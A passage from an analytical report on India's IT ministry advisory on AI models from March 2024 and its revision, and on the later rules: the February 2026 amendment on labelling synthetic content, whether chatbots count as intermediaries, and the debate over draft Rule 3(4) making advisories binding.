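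Another explanation is that the ministry could not have run a permission system. JSA wrote that MeitY revised the advisory "in light of the ambiguities" in the old one. Jameela Sahiba of The Dialogue, a technology policy think tank, had noted in remarks carried by Communications Today that the ministry had not explained how to seek permission or how long it would take. Sharma asked who in India was going to test the models, and how quickly. There was little sign that MeitY had anyone to do it. When Mohanty and Sahu interviewed seventeen officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars later that year, several doubted that the government had the technical expertise or enforcement capacity for any new AI rules.

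JSA's version of this argument is too broad, because most of the ambiguities survived. The practical version fits the text much better. The ministry deleted the permission requirement and the status report, the two duties that would have required its own staff to assess every application and read every report. Almost all the remaining work fell to the companies. The timing also fits, since the ministry replaced the letter on the evening before the reports were due.

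Doubts about the ministry's legal authority probably mattered less, though critics raised them. Sinha found no mention in the letter of a law that let the ministry demand prior approval, and the Internet Governance Project thought a company might challenge the advisory in court, because the IT Rules do not expressly treat AI models as intermediaries or publishers. The permission requirement was the clause most open to such a challenge, since most of the others at least elaborated on an existing rule. Yet the ministry issued the revised letter on the same legal basis, which, The Indian Express observed, left the worry about government overreach in place. If the ministry had come to doubt its powers, it would more likely have rewritten the letter as a voluntary code, or at least removed the threat of prosecution.

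Mohanty and Sahu add a fourth possibility. An official suggested to them that the March 1 advisory came from another agency's influence rather than from MeitY itself. This would help explain why a ministry that generally favoured light regulation issued the letter, and why it gave up the main clause so easily. But the claim comes from one anonymous official, the published account does not name the agency, and by November 2024 MeitY officials had reason to disown the episode. There was a precedent in 2015, when, as Sinha recalled, the government withdrew a draft encryption policy within a month of publishing it and blamed the poor drafting on a junior officer.

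On this evidence, the backlash best explains why the ministry revisited the advisory so soon, and the lack of any procedure for granting permission best explains why it dropped the permission requirement. The two explanations are hard to separate because the missing procedure was one of the critics' complaints.

### Reactions to the revision

The warmest response came from Karthik Nachiappan, a researcher at the National University of Singapore's Institute of South Asian Studies. In *India's Nimble AI Approach*, Nachiappan (2024) saw the quick reversal as proof of the government's agility. He wrote that it had returned responsibility to AI companies while keeping a "hammer" nearby in case their products spread misinformation. He expected OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft to bring untested models to India sooner as a result, and thought this would help AI spread.

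Nachiappan's own account of the first advisory makes this reading harder to accept. He faults the ministry for not saying whom the letter covered or what would happen to a company that ignored it, and writes that the ministers' clarifications "muddied the waters further". The ministry did well to correct its mistake within two weeks, but it might have avoided the mistake if it had consulted developers first. He also cites Nvidia's partnerships with the Indian conglomerates Reliance and Tata as a sign of confidence in India's approach. The companies announced those partnerships in September 2023, six months before either letter, so they cannot be a response to the revision.

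Arjun Adrian D'Souza of the Software Freedom Law Center, a digital rights group, was also favourable. Writing for IAPP, D'Souza called the ministry's approach "rather balanced" and thought the end of the permission requirement had eased fears of over-regulation. In the same article, D'Souza described the revised duties as covering almost everyone in India's AI ecosystem, but did not explain how such a wide reach for a supposedly softened advisory fits with the praise.

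AI Spectrum India was more critical. It objected that nothing in the IT Act expressly allows MeitY to bind AI companies by advisory, that businesses had no public access to the latest version, and that the quick reversal and the clarifications on social media had added to the uncertainty. Its disagreement with D'Souza is largely about what was wrong with the first letter. The revision solved most of the problem for critics who objected mainly to the burden on developers, but not for those who objected to a ministry making policy by letter, since the ministry had now done so again.

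The law firm AZB & Partners said the change "grants relief" to companies offering AI models in India, but warned that the remaining text was so open to interpretation that companies might apply it inconsistently. The firm suggested that companies talk to the government about the kinds of AI they were deploying, so that any later law would take account of the differences between them.

The coverage of the revision includes no public response from the large platforms that received the letter. In its April mailer, nasscom summarised the remaining duties in a neutral paragraph and did not mention that the ministry had dropped the permission requirement. Srinivas, Desai and Casado do not seem to have commented on the revision. TechCrunch's report on the reversal quoted a critical remark that Casado had made two weeks earlier.

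## Whether the advisory was binding, and what became law later

The revised advisory threatened prosecution, but the IT minister had described the letter it replaced as only advice. The lawyers who considered the revised advisory's legal force doubted that it was binding by itself. It could still matter indirectly, because several clauses repeated duties that were already law.

### The legal force of the letter

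AZB & Partners considered the advisory non-binding because it made recommendations and because MeitY had not issued it under an applicable provision of the IT Act. The firm also cited a press report of 4 March as showing that Ashwini Vaishnaw had confirmed this. He spoke eleven days before MeitY issued the revised letter, but it would be odd if that milder letter had more force than the one it replaced.

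The lack of a legal basis is the stronger of the firm's two reasons. The letter does not read like a recommendation, since it demands immediate compliance and mentions prosecution, but that wording could not give MeitY a power it lacked. MeitY's best argument would be that the letter was a guideline under section 79 of the IT Act, which makes safe harbour conditional on following guidelines that the central government prescribes. But section 87 treats those guidelines as a subject for formal rules, and an advisory is not a formal rule.

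Tripathy was more cautious. She agreed that the advisory cited no specific provision as its basis, but pointed out that it referred repeatedly to Rule 3 of the IT Rules, which the government had made under section 87. She read much of the advisory as an explanation of that rule. In her view, the advisory might not be binding "per se", but a company that ignored it could also breach the Rules, which the government could enforce.

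Whether she is right depends on which clause of the advisory is at issue. If a video site ignores the advisory entirely and its users fill it with deepfakes of a bank's chairman promoting a fraud, a victim can sue without relying on the advisory, because Rule 3(1)(b) already obliges the site to make reasonable efforts against impersonation and misinformation. The victim's lawyer might still use the advisory to show that the site knew of the risk, and argue that a reasonable site would have marked such videos. But if the site's only failing is that its chatbot carries no warning about unreliable answers, it has broken no rule, and that omission alone is not a ground for denying it safe harbour.

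Tripathy traced two of the advisory's duties to Rule 3: keeping prohibited content off the service and telling users the consequences of posting it. Intermediaries had to meet these duties even without the advisory, but only to the extent the Rules required. The clause on elections partly restated the Rules, which already covered misinformation. The warning labels for unreliable models, the general duty to prevent bias and the deepfake markers were new and had no legal force of their own. The same was true of the permission requirement while it lasted. Tripathy called it arguably an overreach, because nothing in the Act empowered the ministry to license AI.

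Companies had practical reasons to follow the advisory anyway. AZB & Partners told intermediaries that the duties remained "of interest" to them even if non-binding, and suggested that they might present their position to the government as voluntary compliance. Adding a disclaimer under a text box is a small burden compared with a dispute with the ministry that writes the safe harbour rules. Putting a marker in every edited video is a much larger burden, so a company that doubted that the advisory was binding had more reason to resist that clause.

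No account of the advisory reports a court ruling on it, a prosecution or a loss of safe harbour for ignoring it. *CCG NLUD's Written Submission*, a paper by Sarkar, Srivastava and colleagues from a research centre at National Law University Delhi, discusses several court judgments on intermediaries and the IT Rules. Amnesty International's *Submission on Draft Amendments* (2026) lists six court cases over the Rules. Neither mentions a case about the advisory. MeitY may have pressed companies in private, but ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) reported that no rule had explicitly tied advisories to safe harbour, so platforms could contest or delay acting on them without a clearly defined statutory consequence.

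### The amendment of February 2026

MeitY made one part of the 2024 letter binding almost two years later. It amended the IT Rules by a notification dated 10 February 2026, and the amendment took effect on 20 February, according to JSA's *Amendments to the 2021 intermediary rules* (2026). This time the ministry used the government's rule-making powers under the IT Act, as Bar and Bench (2026) noted. An intermediary that breaks the amended Rules can therefore lose its safe harbour.

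The amendment applies to "synthetically generated information". Business Today (2026) reported that the definition covers only audio, visual and audio-visual content. According to official guidance quoted by ThePrint, the content must also appear real and be "likely to be indistinguishable from a real person or real-world event".

| | Deepfake clause, March 2024 | Amendment, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
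| Legal force | Advice | Binding on intermediaries |
| Media | Text, audio, images and video | Audio, images and video |
| What brings material within it | Possible use as misinformation or a deepfake | Looks real and is likely to pass for a real person or event |
| Ordinary edits | No stated exception | Exempt if they do not distort the meaning |
| Marking | A label or metadata | A prominent label, plus metadata where technically possible |

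The two tests give different results for ordinary material. A photorealistic picture of a street festival that never happened needs a label under the amendment, even if believing it would harm nobody. A cartoon of a politician with an invented quotation probably does not, because nobody would mistake it for a photograph. The cartoon was arguably the greater concern under the 2024 clause, since the quotation could mislead voters.

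Text is the largest omission, so if a chatbot invents a minister's speech, the company behind it need not label the words as synthetic. The general ban on misinformation may still apply when someone posts the speech. The government is still concerned about text. Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026) reports that Jitin Prasada, the minister of state for IT, included text among the threats from deepfakes when he addressed the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, in August 2026.

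The exemption for edits solves a problem the 2024 clause created for makers of ordinary photo software. The official guidance permits changes such as colour adjustment, noise reduction, transcription and compression, provided they do not materially alter or misrepresent the content. A newspaper can brighten a photograph of a rally without labelling it, but doubling the size of the crowd would change the picture's meaning and fall outside the exemption.

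The amendment has stricter marking rules than the 2024 advisory, which a company could satisfy with metadata that most viewers would never see. Open Magazine's *Centre Notifies Strict Guidelines to Counter AI Misinformation and Deepfakes* reports that intermediaries whose tools help people create or share synthetic content must now ensure that it carries a visible label. The draft would have required the label to cover 10 per cent of the visual area, but the final version only requires it to be "prominent", according to Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*. This is easier for designers to work with, but it again leaves unclear how conspicuous a notice has to be.

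Other new duties go well beyond the advisory. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* describes a three-hour deadline for removing unlawful content after an official notice, down from 36 hours. The limit for complaints about nudity or impersonation fell from 24 hours to two. Singh, writing on 7 August 2026, presented the shorter deadlines as proposals. But Prasada had told the Lok Sabha that intermediaries were already subject to them, and Hogan Lovells also treats the three-hour limit as part of the February amendment.

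The amendment does not seem to have changed the status of the reliability labels or the bias clause. Neither appears in the government's July 2026 summary of the amended duties, which covers unlawful synthetic content, labels, metadata and warnings to users. A label that identifies a video as synthetic also serves a different purpose from one that warns users a chatbot may be wrong.

### Whether a chatbot is an intermediary

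The IT Rules impose these duties on intermediaries, so their effect on AI companies depends on how the IT Act defines "intermediary". In July 2026 a member of the Lok Sabha asked whether the definition covered generative AI services, including chatbots. The member also asked whether the government would issue guidelines to distinguish systems that help users reach other people's content from systems that generate their own.

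Prasada replied in writing on 29 July that the answer "depends upon the nature of the service provided" and the functions the system performs, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). He gave the same answer on eligibility for safe harbour. He made no commitment on guidelines and said only that the government was consulting interested parties and would take any new measure through its usual procedures.

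The reply is probably correct in law, because the Act defines an intermediary in relation to particular records. A search engine may be an intermediary for the pages it links to but not for the summary its AI model writes above them. But the reply does very little to help a company classify a chatbot, and it does not resolve the difficulty that Gemini's self-written answers raised in 2024.

A company that successfully argued it was not an intermediary would escape the due diligence duties, including the new labels, but would have no claim to safe harbour. If it accepts the status, it takes on those duties, and section 79 may still not protect its chatbot's answers, since the section covers only third-party information. The threat of losing safe harbour is therefore weaker for such a company than for a social network, which depends on that protection for millions of posts a day.

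### Draft Rule 3(4)

On 30 March 2026 the ministry proposed to give its advisories the legal force they had lacked. MeitY's *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders on the Draft amendments* (2026) contains a new Rule 3(4), which would require intermediaries to follow any advisory, guideline or similar instruction that the ministry issues by written order, and would make compliance part of their due diligence under section 79.

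The draft limits this power. Each document would have to relate to the implementation, interpretation or operation of the intermediary duties in Part II of the Rules. It would also have to specify its statutory provision or legal basis, state which intermediaries it covered and what they had to do, and be consistent with the Act and the Rules.

MeitY's description of the amendments as "clarificatory and procedural in nature" is hard to accept for Rule 3(4). The rule would be largely unnecessary if advisories already bound intermediaries, and the same notice lists stronger enforceability as one of its aims. The law firm Khaitan & Co (2026) saw the proposal as a move from periodic regulation to continuous supervision, in which the ministry could add to platforms' duties in response to a fraud campaign or a deepfake incident.

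The draft leaves unclear how much immunity a platform would lose by ignoring an advisory. ThePrint wrote that the platform would lose it for all the content on its systems. Sarkar and colleagues thought that a platform ignoring an advisory on deepfakes, for example, would risk its immunity only "for that particular content". ThePrint's reading would make almost any advisory too dangerous for a large platform to ignore, while a company might sometimes decide to take the risk under the narrower one.

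The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, called on the ministry to withdraw the proposals. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *Union Government proposes IT Rules amendments, IFF warns of expanded executive control*, it said the ministry's actions showed signs of "digital authoritarianism". It wanted the government to wait for the courts to decide the pending challenges to the IT Rules, and to pursue its aims through a new Act of Parliament instead of rules that might exceed the existing Act.

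Amnesty International also demanded withdrawal. It objected that advisories, unlike laws, do not go through parliamentary scrutiny and public consultation, and that the ministry can change them at short notice. International human rights law requires restrictions on expression to be "provided by law", which in Amnesty's view excludes vague executive notices. Amnesty also noted that the draft does not say whether the ministry must publish its directions. The 2024 episode supports this concern, because MeitY published neither March letter online at the time, and lawyers disagreed about what the second one contained.

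The Global Network Initiative, a forum on technology and human rights, argued in its *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* that the draft rule "collapses the distinction between a lawful order and an administrative preference". Under the Supreme Court's judgment in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the forum wrote, platforms must act on a court order or a government notification, both of which can be challenged. If an advisory carries the same risk as an order, a cautious platform will treat it as one and remove lawful speech. The forum asked the government to withdraw the draft or revise it substantially.

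Sarkar and colleagues make the most detailed legal case against the draft. They argue that section 87 lets the government make rules specifying due diligence steps, but not a rule that makes every future instruction one of those steps. They add that the Act requires the government to lay rules before Parliament, and that the draft would let the ministry create binding duties without laying them before Parliament. They cite a 2024 Bombay High Court ruling that the government exceeded its powers under section 87 when it amended the Rules to set up a fact-checking unit. That ruling makes a successful challenge to Rule 3(4) plausible. Their other precedent is less helpful because accounts of it differ. They say the same court held in 2021 that Rule 9, on digital publishers, went beyond the Act, but Amnesty describes the order as a stay of parts of that rule.

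The ministry would presumably answer that the draft confines advisories to duties already in the Rules and requires each to cite its legal basis. Those limits improve on the practice of 2024, but their weakness is that the ministry would be the first to judge whether an advisory meets them. Sarkar and colleagues single out the word "interpretation", because it would let the ministry issue its own reading of the Rules without immediate judicial oversight.

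If Rule 3(4) were in force, MeitY could try to bring back the permission requirement with a new letter stating that "reasonable efforts" under Rule 3(1)(b) include obtaining government approval before launching an unreliable model. A company would have a strong argument that this was a new licensing duty inconsistent with the Act, rather than an interpretation of the rule. But it would have to make that argument in court while its safe harbour was at risk, whereas founders in March 2024 could complain on X and wait.

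### The status of the draft and its reach

Rule 3(4) was still a proposal on 22 August 2026, when Hindustan Times published *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances*. A government official told the newspaper that MeitY might notify the rule separately from the rest of the package. As of early December 2026, there were no reports that the ministry had done so.

As far as the public record shows, the Second Amendment Rules, the package that contains Rule 3(4), are not law. IndiaLaw LLP describes them as "promulgated" by MeitY, but the ministry's own document is a draft, with blanks for the Gazette number and the date of commencement, and it lists the amendment of 10 February as the latest change to the Rules. The February amendment is law, and its similar name probably adds to the confusion.

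Even if MeitY notified draft Rule 3(4), it probably could not use the rule to enforce the 2024 advisory. The draft does not mention advisories already issued, and its conditions on form describe what each document "shall" contain, which suggests that the rule covers documents the ministry has yet to write. The phrase "any clarification, advisory, order" might still be wide enough to include earlier advisories, and the ministry could argue that it was requiring only future compliance.

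The 2024 letter would also be unlikely to meet those conditions. As Tripathy noted, it cited no specific provision as its basis, and it was vague about which companies it covered. Its bias clause and reliability labels do not correspond to any specific duty in Part II. MeitY would have to issue a new letter, and could safely include only the clauses that explain existing rules.

The ministry has continued to write to platforms. In October 2026, during protests, it urged them to act quickly on misleading content and called for labels, context and awareness campaigns, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests* (2026). It added that any action they took had to comply with the IT Act and the Rules.

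Advisories can also serve users. Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reported on 2 December that MeitY had called on platforms to share government takedown notices, including the alleged violation, with the people affected. The advisory does not cover blocking orders under section 69A of the Act. Without Rule 3(4), a platform that ignores this advisory faces no clearer penalty than one that ignored the March 2024 advisory.
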